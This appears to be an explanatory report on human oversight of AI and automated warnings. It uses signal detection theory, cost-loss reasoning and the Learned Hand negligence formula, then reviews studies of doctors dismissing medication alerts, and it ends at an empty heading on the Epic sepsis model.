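# Human oversight of AI outputs: when not acting on a warning is appropriate and when it is negligent

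## What an intervention rate shows and what it leaves out

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches what the system produces and steps in when something looks wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and they judge its success by how much rarer and less severe it makes harm. The idea is older than AI. People have supervised automatic equipment in aviation, nuclear power and factories for decades. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act now requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems.

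Overseers usually change nothing. Doctors dismiss most medication alerts, and programmers approve nearly every step that a coding agent proposes. The intervention rate is the share of reviewed cases in which the overseer changes what would otherwise happen, whether by stopping, correcting or escalating. It is easy to calculate from software logs, but it doesn't show whether oversight works, because an expert who finds nearly every serious error and someone who clicks at random can both have a rate of 3%.

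### Two arrangements and two meanings of "override"

Doing nothing can mean either dismissing a machine's warning or accepting its decision, depending on what happens by default. When a hospital computer flags a prescription as dangerous, the prescription still goes ahead unless the doctor changes it. When software rejects a job applicant, the rejection stands unless a recruiter reverses it.

The useful comparison for an intervention rate depends on which outputs the overseer sees. An overseer who receives warnings sees only the cases the machine has flagged, so the useful comparison is with the positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are correct. The false omission rate, the share of "nothing found" outputs that are wrong, measures errors among the cases this overseer doesn't see. An overseer who can veto a machine's decisions sees all of its outputs, so the useful comparison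 is with the system's error rate.

The word "override" has opposite meanings in medical papers on alerts and in writing about AI oversight. A doctor who "overrides" an alert closes it and carries on as planned, whereas a person who overrides an AI system replaces its output with their own decision. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who judges an AI finding to be wrong and changes the report. A 90% override rate for hospital alerts therefore means that doctors carried on as planned after nine in ten alerts, while the same rate for an AI diagnostic tool would mean that they rejected nine in ten of its outputs. Below, "override" means only replacing an output, and "dismissal" means closing a warning without doing what it advises.

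### Reasons for leaving things as they are

Deliberate non-action means leaving things as they are after weighing the case and finding a reason to do so. It is a normal result of oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe the overseer's work as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and the overseer can decide to do nothing. Inertia means leaving things as they are because nobody weighed the case. The outcome doesn't determine which of the two occurred. A reviewer who approves a file without reading it shows inertia even if the file is perfect. Approving a file after studying it and finding good grounds is deliberate non-action, even if the approval turns out to be wrong.

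Rubber-stamping is a form of inertia in which the overseer formally approves outputs without examining them. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), considers oversight effective only where the person's involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, which formal approval alone cannot have.

One psychological pattern that often lies behind inertia is alert fatigue, a decline in attention to warnings after exposure to many, most of them unimportant or false. It differs from sensible discounting. Suppose one nurse has learned that a certain alarm is usually wrong and wants a second sign before running to the bedside, while another no longer notices the alarm. Both will respond less often than they did in their first week, but the first has drawn a correct lesson from experience and the second has lost the ability to pick out the true alarms.

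Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes people relying on the automated answer instead of looking for information themselves, which makes it hard for them to notice the system's errors. It also describes the opposite failing, in which people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, override accurate or fair outputs. A higher intervention rate is therefore not an improvement in itself.

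### Hits, misses and thresholds

Signal detection theory, a standard method for studying how people and instruments distinguish signals from noise, provides the measurements that an intervention rate lacks. When a person reviews a machine's decisions and can stop them, the signal is an error in the machine's output. Each review ends in one of four ways.

| | The output is wrong | The output is sound |
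|---|---|---|
| The overseer stops it | Hit | False alarm |
| The overseer lets it through | Miss | Correct rejection |

("Correct rejection" is an awkward name in this setting, since the overseer accepts the output. What the overseer rejects is the idea that it contains an error.)

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the overseer stops. From these Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, calculate two quantities in the usual way:

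d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(3%) is about −1.88. Two bell curves of equal width represent how suspicious sound outputs and wrong outputs look to the overseer. Discrimination, or d′, is the distance between the two peaks. If it is zero, the curves coincide and the overseer cannot tell sound outputs from wrong ones. The threshold, c, is the point at which the overseer starts to intervene, measured from halfway between the peaks. An overseer with a high positive c needs a lot of evidence before intervening, while one with a negative c intervenes readily.

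Separating an overseer's ability to detect errors from their willingness to intervene matters because the remedies differ. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models act as the overseers, points out that accuracy can change because the judge distinguishes flawed work from sound work better or because the judge has grown more suspicious. Better information or training might help an overseer whose d′ is low, but would do little for one who detects errors well enough and is reluctant to intervene because a manager disapproves of stoppages.

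In Benk and Miller's own experiment, AI recommendations shifted people's thresholds without significantly changing their performance. The experiment asked 290 people in Britain to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some participants had no help, some received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence without any recommendation. Neither accuracy nor discrimination (d′) differed significantly between the groups. But participants who received recommendations required less evidence before declaring a theme present. Their threshold (c) was lower by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and by 0.34 with an explanation as well. Participants who knew more about the task had better discrimination, but their knowledge had no effect on their threshold. A word puzzle is very different from hospital work, and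 a "hit" in this study meant spotting a theme, not catching an AI's mistake. Still, an auditor who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change in threshold.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, make the fullest case for applying signal detection theory to AI. They argue that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors, which they define to include both inaccurate and unfair outputs. An overseer's sensitivity (d′) is the ability to detect these errors, and response bias (c) is the tendency to report an error given some perceived evidence of one. Features of the task, the system and the person can each affect both sensitivity and response bias.

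Unfairness is harder to fit into this scheme than inaccuracy. A scan either shows a haemorrhage or does not, but Langer and his co-authors note that nobody can sort outputs into hits and misses for fairness until somebody chooses a standard of fairness. A standard of equal rejection rates for men and women will classify different hiring decisions as errors than a standard of equal error rates. Some unfairness also shows up only across many decisions, so even an attentive recruiter who examines applications one at a time may be unable to see it.

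### Two overseers who both intervene 3% of the time

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. A skilled overseer stops 300 outputs, including 160 of the wrong ones. Another overseer stops 300 at random and catches about six errors, because only 2% of all outputs are wrong.

| | Skilled overseer | Random overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | 3% | 3% |
| Errors caught | 160 | about 6 |
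| Errors let through | 40 | about 194 |
| Sound outputs stopped | 140 | about 294 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 3% |
| False alarm rate | 1.4% | 3% |
| d′ | about 3.0 | 0 |
| c | about 0.7 | about 1.9 |

Random stopping gives a d′ of zero whether it stops 3% of outputs or 60%. It stops the same share of wrong outputs as sound ones, so the two terms in the formula cancel.

Overall accuracy is hardly a better guide than the intervention rate. The skilled overseer is right on 98.2% of outputs, while somebody who approved all 10,000 without opening one would be right on 98.0%. When errors are rare, nearly all unread approvals are correct, so inertia can last for years in an organisation without anybody noticing.

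When the system's error rate is known, the intervention rate sets a minimum on the overseer's mistakes. An overseer who intervenes less often than the system errs must miss at least the difference. If the system makes 200 errors and the overseer stops only 50 outputs, then even if every stop was right, the overseer missed 150 errors and caught only 25%. Likewise, an overseer who stops 300 outputs when only 200 are wrong has stopped at least 100 sound ones. The rate shows nothing beyond these limits. In particular, a rate above the error rate is no evidence that the overseer catches any errors.

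The hit rate is hard to measure because the log does not show the errors an overseer misses. One way to estimate it is to re-examine a random sample of accepted outputs. But in the example, a sample of 500 would contain few errors by which to judge a person's work, about two if the skilled overseer had reviewed the outputs and about ten if the random one had.

A seeded test gets around the shortage by placing known errors among the real cases, without telling the overseer which they are, and counting how many the overseer stops. *Beyond Accuracy* uses seeded errors to calculate the hit rates of its language-model overseers. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments on a similar task, in which people confirmed or rejected information that an AI had extracted. Changing what participants saw before the task, or how the information looked during it, significantly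 changed how well they found the errors. A poor score may therefore reflect how the task was presented as much as the overseer's ability.

Seeded tests also have weaknesses. If an overseer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of the hit rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. The planted errors also need to resemble real ones, or the test measures the wrong skill. An overseer who never intervenes has no calculable d′, because z(0%) is minus infinity. Statisticians can make small corrections to the counts to produce a figure, but it then depends heavily on the correction.

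### Why most warnings can be wrong

When a person decides whether to act on a machine's warnings, a very low intervention rate may simply reflect how rare the danger is. Suppose a condition affects 1% of cases, and a detector flags 90% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and 10% of the harmless ones (its false alarm rate). Among 10,000 cases, 100 are real, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless cases. Of the 1,080 warnings, 90 are correct, which is a positive predictive value of about 8%.

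The detector is fairly good, with a d′ of about 2.6. But harmless cases outnumber real ones by 99 to 1, so even a modest false alarm rate produces far more false warnings than true ones. If the condition affected 10% of cases, half of the same detector's warnings would be correct. If it affected 0.1%, fewer than one in a hundred would be.

The false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that the machine flags, is 10%. It is easy to confuse with the false discovery rate, the share of warnings that are wrong, which is 92%. An overseer with perfect judgment would therefore dismiss 92% of these 1,080 warnings.

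The warnings are still informative. The chance that a case is real is about 8% after a warning and about 0.1% without one, since only 10 of the 8,920 unflagged cases were real. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best strategy for a person assisted by a warning system uses two thresholds, so that the person needs less evidence to act after an alert than without one. Some reliance on the system is therefore rational, and it becomes automation bias when the person relies on the system more than its accuracy justifies.

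### When acting is worth its cost

Whether an 8% chance is enough to act on depends on what is at stake. Suppose that acting costs C, whether or not the danger is real, and that acting on a real danger prevents a harm of size L. If the chance that the danger is real is p, then not acting costs p × L on average. Acting is the cheaper course when C is smaller than p × L, which means when

p > C / L

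An overseer should act on a warning when the chance of harm is greater than the burden of acting divided by L, the harm that acting would prevent. The burden has to include everything that acting does to people when the warning is false, such as leaving a patient without a useful drug. L may be much less than the total harm.

Roulston and Smith apply the rule to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. They suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to the flock, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. The ratio of cost to loss is therefore $60 to $600, or 0.1. The boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his warnings could then be false. The villagers stopped responding when about 67% of his warnings had been false, so on these figures they were wrong to stop.

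The same arithmetic can justify ignoring warnings. The table below compares three policies for the detector with the 8% positive predictive value. Each action adds 1 unit to a policy's total. Looking into a warning adds a tenth of a unit and, for simplicity, always reveals the truth. The totals also include the harm from the ten real cases that drew no warning.

| Policy | Total cost if each harm costs 10 | Total cost if each harm costs 20 |
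|---|---|---|
| Ignore every warning | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Act on every warning | 1,180 | 1,280 |
| Look into each warning and act on the real ones | 298 | 398 |

When each harm costs 10, the ratio C/L is 10%, which is above the 8% chance of harm, so ignoring every warning is better than acting on every warning. When each harm costs 20, the ratio drops to 5% and acting on every warning is better. In both columns, the policy with the lowest cost is to look at each warning before deciding whether to act. An overseer who does this acts on only 90 of 1,080 warnings, so even a careful overseer has a high dismissal rate. Someone who closes all 1,080 unread has a rate only eight percentage points higher, but this costs more than three times as much. Looking usually costs much less than acting, so a warning too weak to justify acting can still justify a look. This advantage shrinks if looking is expensive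 or tells the overseer little.

The rule also determines how readily an overseer should stop a machine's decisions. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows that the best threshold depends on how common the signal is, how well the detector distinguishes it from noise, and the ratio of harms to benefits. For the skilled overseer who stops 300 outputs in 10,000, that threshold is best if stopping an output does about a seventh as much harm as an error. If an error did a hundred times as much harm as a stop, the same overseer, with no change in ability, should stop nearly 12% of outputs, and most of those stops would be false alarms. So no single intervention rate is correct for a given overseer and system, and a critic who calls 3% too low is making a claim, stated or not, about how the harm of an error compares with the harm of a stop.

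The rule minimises the average loss, but some organisations have more reason to fear a rare disaster than a slightly worse average. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) considers a month of daily forecasts of a hazard that strikes one day in thirty, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. The average total loss is lowest when the forecaster raises a false alarm on 8% of the harmless days, but the risk of an unusually large total loss is lowest at 23%. An organisation that needs to avoid a very bad month should therefore accept many more false alarms.

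People also do not respond to warnings as the rule assumes. Roulston and Smith add a "cry wolf effect" to their model, so that people comply less often when forecasters warn on weaker evidence. In the simplest version, the share of people who comply equals the probability at which forecasters issue the warning. If protection costs almost nothing compared with the loss, forecasters in this version do best to warn only above a probability of about 58%, whereas the ordinary rule would have them warn at almost any sign of danger. Roulston and Smith concede that the real relationship between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood, but it is plausible that more false alarms reduce compliance. If so, whoever decides how many warnings to send is partly responsible when people ignore them.

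### From the cost rule to negligence

American judges reached almost the same inequality. Its best-known statement is in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944 two men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges in New York harbour. The lines failed, and a barge called the *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the watchman had left 21 hours earlier. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

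Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the watchman's absence was a fault that should reduce what the barge owner could recover. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if B is less than P × L. Dividing both sides by L gives P > B / L, which is the cost rule with the burden of a precaution in place of the cost of acting.

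The formula closely resembles the cost rule, but the two apply to different kinds of decision. A villager deciding whether to run to the flock weighs his own lost hour against his own sheep. In a negligence case, the burden usually falls on one party and the injury on another, and the injury to others counts in full. The precaution is also often a standing practice, such as keeping a watchman aboard during working hours, whereas the cost rule deals with a single warning. The court also had no numbers, and Hand reasoned from the short January days, the wartime bustle and the barges constantly moving in and out. He accepted that a watchman must go ashore at times, and he left open whether one had to be aboard at night. He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the watchman had an excuse for being away. This watchman had no excuse, and the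 court treated his made-up story as evidence of that.

In any case, the formula covers only one part of negligence. In most American states a person who sues must prove four elements:

- The defendant owed the injured person a duty of care.
- The defendant breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care.
- The breach caused the harm.
- Harm in fact occurred.

CALI's *Module 3*, a chapter of a torts casebook, warns students against confusing duty with breach. Duty concerns whether the defendant owed this person anything, and breach concerns what could reasonably be expected of the defendant in the circumstances. The formula belongs under breach. Teaching notes in Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* apply it by identifying a precaution that a reasonable person would have taken but the defendant did not, and then asking how burdensome it would have been.

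Inertia and negligence are therefore different. A reviewer who approves everything unread is not liable in negligence if, by luck, nobody is harmed. But someone who weighs a warning carefully may well be liable if they demand far too much evidence before acting. A bad outcome doesn't prove a breach either, because P is the probability before the outcome was known. If an overseer reasonably dismisses warnings that each have a 2% chance of being right, about one in fifty of those warnings will be true.

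An inattentive overseer can also escape blame for harm that paying attention would not have prevented. In the case of the *Anna C*, the Second Circuit let the owner recover the collision damages in full despite the watchman's absence, because nothing suggested that the men from the tug would have listened to him if he had been there to protest. But the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking, because a watchman on board would have found the leak and called for help.

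### The overseer and the organisation

The barge's owner bore that third, not the watchman. The Second Circuit likewise held the Grace Line, the shipping company that had chartered the tug, responsible for the carelessness of its employee, one of the two men who had adjusted the lines. An employer may have to pay for a worker's fault even if it did nothing wrong itself. But an organisation can also be at fault itself, and this may matter more in AI oversight, because the organisation decides how many cases each person reviews, what they see and what happens to them if they slow the work down.

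Suppose a company gives a reviewer 300 cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves 96 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the day's cases need 25 hours of work. The burden of checking them all properly is impossibly high for the reviewer, but for the company it is the wages of two or three more reviewers. Under the formula, the reviewer is therefore not negligent, but the company is if the harm from unchecked errors is likely and serious enough.

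Sterz and colleagues say that to oversee a system effectively, a person needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job. The organisation supplies much of this. A stop button that does nothing gives the overseer no power. A job can also be so dull that an ordinary person's attention is bound to wander, and their example is monitoring a fleet of self-driving cars on which almost nothing ever happens. Gaube and colleagues identify another obstacle, productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. They also warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. When they tried their planning template on a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

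An overloaded reviewer still bears some responsibility. The reviewer can spend more than 96 seconds on the most dangerous cases and can tell a manager that the workload makes real checking impossible. Both take little effort, so failing to do either is harder to excuse than failing to read every file. But the organisation usually knows more, because it can measure how often the system errs and holds the logs for every reviewer. A company that knows its system is wrong 2% of the time and sees its reviewers stopping half a percent of outputs can work out that at least three-quarters of the errors are getting through.

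## Hospital doctors who dismiss medication and sepsis alerts

Hospitals keep logs of this kind for prescriptions, and researchers have used them to study dismissed medication alerts since at least 2000. Poly, Islam and colleagues reviewed 23 such studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) and found average dismissal rates between 46% and 96%. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules that people wrote, not from AI, so the evidence about them is older and more extensive. It includes thousands of dismissals that experts later judged one at a time.

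### How prescribing software raises an alert

When a doctor enters an order, the software compares the new drug with the patient's recorded drugs, allergies, age and test results, and shows a warning if the combination matches one of its rules. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in Boston with about 5,000 rules for drugs that interact badly. For life-threatening pairs, the doctor had to stop one of the drugs before going on. For pairs likely to cause serious injury, the doctor could cancel the order or dismiss the alert by picking a reason from a list, such as "will monitor as recommended". Milder warnings appeared without interrupting the doctor.

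A rule like this uses only what is in the patient's record. Some of the Boston doctors explained that the patient had already stopped taking one of the two drugs, or that they were tapering the patient off one, which the software could not detect.

An alert can also follow its rule correctly and still be useless. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) counted 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals over two and a half years. Doctors dismissed 95.2% of them. Nearly 80% of the alerts were warnings about duplicate drugs. A doctor who wants to give nine milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, has to combine tablets of different strengths, which alone can set off several duplicate alerts. Orders for inpatients averaged more than three alerts each.

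The reasons that doctors enter when they dismiss an alert are weak evidence of whether they thought about it, so somebody has to read the patient's notes to find out whether the dismissal was sound. In the Saudi hospitals, 68% of the explanations that doctors typed were nonsense such as "CCCC". But a doctor who gives no explanation may still have had a reason. Slight and colleagues found 80 dismissals for which the doctor had chosen "other" and explained nothing, and in 70 of them the patient's notes contained a possible reason.

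### How researchers judge a dismissal

A group of doctors, pharmacists and sometimes nurses usually writes criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and their own experience. Reviewers, often two working independently, then apply the criteria to the patient's record and settle disagreements by discussion.

Slight and colleagues applied a version of this method to 24,849 drug interaction alerts from 36 primary-care practices between 2009 and 2011. Doctors and other prescribers dismissed 60.2% of them. That rate is low for the field, probably because the hospital group had spent years pruning its alert rules. Among prescribers who had received at least 20 alerts, the researchers took the 62 with the highest dismissal rates and randomly selected eight dismissals from each, for a total of 496.

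A physician and a pharmacist screened the sampled dismissals, mainly by the drugs involved. They counted a dismissal as inappropriate if the two drugs together raised the risk of a listed harm. They found 338 of the 496 dismissals, about 68%, appropriate. The most common dangers among the 158 inappropriate dismissals were a sharp fall in blood pressure (45 cases), a toxic excess of serotonin called serotonin syndrome (34), and heart damage (26). Of the 62 prescribers, 37 had at least three inappropriate dismissals among the eight sampled from each.

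The researchers then checked whether the doctors had done what they promised. A doctor who dismissed an alert about digoxin, a heart drug, and chose "will monitor" had to order a blood test within two weeks, and one who dismissed an alert about methotrexate had three days. Doctors promised to monitor in 121 of the appropriate dismissals and did so in 43 of them, or 35.5%. Across all 338 appropriate dismissals, they carried out the intended action in 214. So only 43% of the original 496 dismissals both appeared appropriate and were followed by the intended action.

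This matters because the monitoring was often what made dismissing the alert reasonable. Prescribing two interacting drugs can be good medicine if the doctor watches the patient's blood levels, but promising to watch them and then not doing so is closer to inertia. The log doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

The 68% figure covers only the heaviest dismissers among the 1,718 prescribers in the practices. Their colleagues probably dismissed alerts more selectively and would have scored better, but the study can't confirm this, since a doctor may also dismiss many alerts because their patients trigger many pointless ones. The researchers also didn't judge the alerts that doctors accepted, so the study gives no hit rate.

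Poly and colleagues show how much the answer depends on the type of alert.

| Type of alert | Share that doctors dismissed | Share of dismissals that reviewers called appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

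(One kidney study that the review lists falls lower still, at 12%.)

In these studies, a high dismissal rate doesn't indicate poor judgment. In one intensive-care study in the review, doctors dismissed 97.1% of kidney alerts, and reviewers agreed with 87.5% of those dismissals. The same doctors dismissed 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, and reviewers agreed with 14.3% of those dismissals. When nearly all alerts of a type are worth following, the few dismissals are mostly mistakes.

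Some of the spread comes from the reviewers. Poly and colleagues list a second study, by several of the same researchers as the Boston one, that covers the same three years and reports the same 60.2% dismissal rate for interaction alerts. But it rates only 12% of the dismissals as appropriate, compared with 68% in the Boston study. The doctors can hardly have behaved so differently, so the gap must come largely from how the researchers chose the cases and what they counted as appropriate. Reviewers within a study usually agree closely, which shows that they applied the same criteria consistently but not that the criteria were right.

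### The right dismissal rate with half the true alerts missed

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, judged the alert and the doctor's response separately, so a hit rate can be estimated. They reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul, where warnings appeared beside the order and doctors did not have to click on them.

| | Alert relevant to the patient | Alert irrelevant |
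|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed it | 13 | 8 |
| Doctor dismissed it | 15 | 340 |
| Reviewers could not decide about the response | 0 | 6 |

Only 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) were relevant, so a doctor who judged every alert correctly would have dismissed the other 354 (92.7%). The actual doctors dismissed 355, almost exactly the right number, but those included 15 of the 28 relevant alerts.

Reviewers approved of 92.4% of the doctors' responses, but closing every alert unread would have scored about the same. The doctors still did better than that, because they followed 46% of the relevant alerts and only about 2% of the irrelevant ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.9, which means they could tell the two apart, and a c of about 1.0, which means they were strongly inclined to dismiss alerts.

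These figures are rough. With only 28 relevant alerts, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 28% to 66%. The sample came only from the 20 kinds of medication alert that doctors dismissed most often among those the team could assess. The reviewers also agreed poorly about whether a response was appropriate. Their kappa was 0.28, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed reported kappas of 0.79 to 0.97.

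Park and colleagues also found that logs can undercount dismissals. Many doctors withdrew a flagged order, which the log recorded as compliance, and then placed the same order again within 48 hours. In an earlier study based on logs alone, the team had put the dismissal rate at 61.9%. The choice of alerts and a change of rule supplier may explain part of the difference between the studies, but a hospital that relies only on logs will probably overestimate how often its doctors follow alerts.

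### Whether patients came to harm

Most researchers have assessed whether dismissing an alert was appropriate, but not whether the patient was harmed. Of the 23 studies in the 2020 review, only five looked for adverse drug events, which are injuries from a medicine. All five reported more of these events after inappropriate dismissals.

*Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) examined 1,418 dismissed warnings about high doses in the intensive-care units of a Boston hospital. Reviewers called 88.8% of the dismissals appropriate. Among cases where the patient then received the drug, there were 5.0 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate dismissals and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. The paper cites earlier intensive-care work in which the rate after inappropriate dismissals was up to six times the rate after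 appropriate ones.

That fourfold difference rests on a single patient. Only 20 of the 159 inappropriate dismissals ended with the patient getting the drug, and one of those patients was harmed. The other ten cases of harm followed 791 appropriate dismissals. The paper reports the difference as highly significant, but if the risk had been the same in both groups, there would still be about a 24% chance of at least one of the eleven cases falling in the group of 20. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that harm was rare than that inappropriate dismissals caused it.

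The other 139 inappropriate orders never reached the patient, which may be the more useful finding. Wong, Rehr and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or the prescribers themselves caught the mistake later. Several people handle a hospital prescription, so a careless dismissal is less dangerous there than where the overseer is the last check. Under the negligence formula, these later checks lower the probability of harm, though they don't excuse the carelessness. A hospital that cuts its pharmacy staff therefore makes every careless dismissal more dangerous.

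AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes a larger review of the same kind, covering more than 47,000 dismissed alerts in intensive care. The review identified seven adverse events, which were again more likely after mistaken dismissals. Serious harm from any one dismissal seems to be very uncommon. But these studies are observational, and patients whose doctors wrongly dismiss alerts may also be sicker or harder to treat.

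### Overload and repetition

Alert fatigue is the standard explanation for high dismissal rates, but the term covers at least two problems. Doctors may have too much to take in, or they may stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. A hospital would address the first by cutting work or alerts, and the second by retiring or redesigning old alerts.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested these ideas separately in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The records included nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The table shows the share of reminders accepted by clinicians above and below the median on each measure.

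| Measure | Above the median | Below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seen per year | 20.7% | 21.7% |
| Reminders per visit | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 17.0% | 25.4% |

The number of patients made no significant difference to the acceptance rate. After adjusting for other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year, was associated with a 10% lower rate. So the evidence points to a large number of alerts within one visit, many of which the clinician has already answered, rather than to general busyness.

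Acceptance did not fall simply because a reminder had been in use for a while. Of six newly introduced reminders, only the one for flu vaccination in older patients showed an early peak in acceptance and then a decline, and many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six is a small sample, and Ancker and colleagues cite a trial with the opposite result, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

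Drug alerts were harder to analyse because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the acceptance rate could hardly fall further. Once a clinician had dismissed a drug alert for a patient, they dismissed 99.9% of its repeats.

That last figure could reflect fatigue or good sense. A doctor who has checked that a patient takes two drugs safely has little reason to check again at each renewal. Ancker and colleagues did not judge whether individual dismissals were right, so their data can't show which explanation is correct. They do cite a review of patient records on warfarin alerts, in which the only factor associated with inappropriate dismissals was the number of unimportant alerts that arrived at the same moment. This suggests that clutter makes doctors' decisions worse as well as making them comply less.

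Timing adds to the problem. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), staff described quickly closing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. Some also said that useless alerts tired them less than one might expect, because they had stopped relying on them. This means that a true alert from the same system would probably go unread.

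### What happens when hospitals remove alerts

If doctors dismiss alerts because too many are irrelevant, removing the irrelevant ones should reduce dismissals. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that removed irrelevant drug interaction alerts, after which pharmacists' dismissal rate fell from 93% to 86%.

This saves time, but it doesn't prove that anyone paid closer attention. Suppose pharmacists act on 70 of every 1,000 alerts. If the hospital removes 500 that everyone dismissed, the pharmacists act on the same 70 out of 500, and the dismissal rate drops from 93% to 86% without any change in behaviour. To show that attention improved, a hospital would need to count how many of the important alerts its staff caught before and after the removal.

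Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its own carefully pruned alert system with a commercial one. Wong, Wright and colleagues compared dismissals under the two systems in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (2017). Alerts rose about fivefold after the change, and doctors dismissed a larger share of some types. The dismissal rate can therefore depend on the software as well as on the doctors.

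Hospitals can review dismissed alerts to decide which ones to remove. In the high-dose study by Wong, Rehr and colleagues, doctors dismissed 262 warnings about insulin infusions, and reviewers agreed with every dismissal. Nearly a third of all dismissed warnings concerned continuous infusions, and almost all of those doses followed the hospital's own guidelines. For ceftazidime, an antibiotic, reviewers disagreed with 25 of 45 dismissals. The hospital could remove the infusion warnings with very little risk, but doctors seem to need the ceftazidime warnings even though they often dismiss them.

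Drug-allergy alerts are an obvious place to cut. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined all 101,492 of them from 2023 at a large hospital in Alabama, where prescribers dismissed 98.9%. The prescribed drug matched the one in the patient's allergy list in only 9.7% of cases. The rest involved a related drug, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded reaction to morphine.

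In 70% of the alerts, the patient had previously received the drug that triggered the warning. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts because the patient apparently tolerates the drug. The lower figure is the safer guide because it counts only patients who received the drug after someone recorded the allergy, whereas the higher one includes patients whose earlier dose might have caused the reaction. Even the lower figure assumes that patients who received a drug tolerated it, and the hospital has not tried removing the alerts.

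In the same data, prescribers dismissed 98.9% of these alerts when the patient had a record of taking the drug and 98.8% when there was no such record. If they were dismissing alerts because they knew that the patient had taken the drug safely, the second figure should have been lower. They also dismissed 98.5% of alerts for reactions that can kill, such as anaphylaxis. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they expect these alerts and pick a meaningless reason for dismissing them. Masud and colleagues accept that automatic dismissal may explain the pattern as well as good judgment does.

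Most of the dismissals may well have been correct, but a dismissal rate that barely changes with the level of danger suggests that few prescribers were weighing each alert. The Saudi results show that this is particularly risky with allergies. Alsaidan and colleagues judged 79% of the 307 dismissals they reviewed appropriate, but only 62% of those for drug allergies and 43% of those for newly recorded ones.

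A hospital that keeps an alert running when only one in fifty of its warnings is useful has in effect decided that its doctors will ignore it. But removing false warnings doesn't prevent all inappropriate dismissals. The Boston primary-care system had already cut most of its false warnings, and those who dismissed alerts most often still dismissed about a third of their sampled alerts inappropriately.

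### A learned warning: the Epic sepsis model

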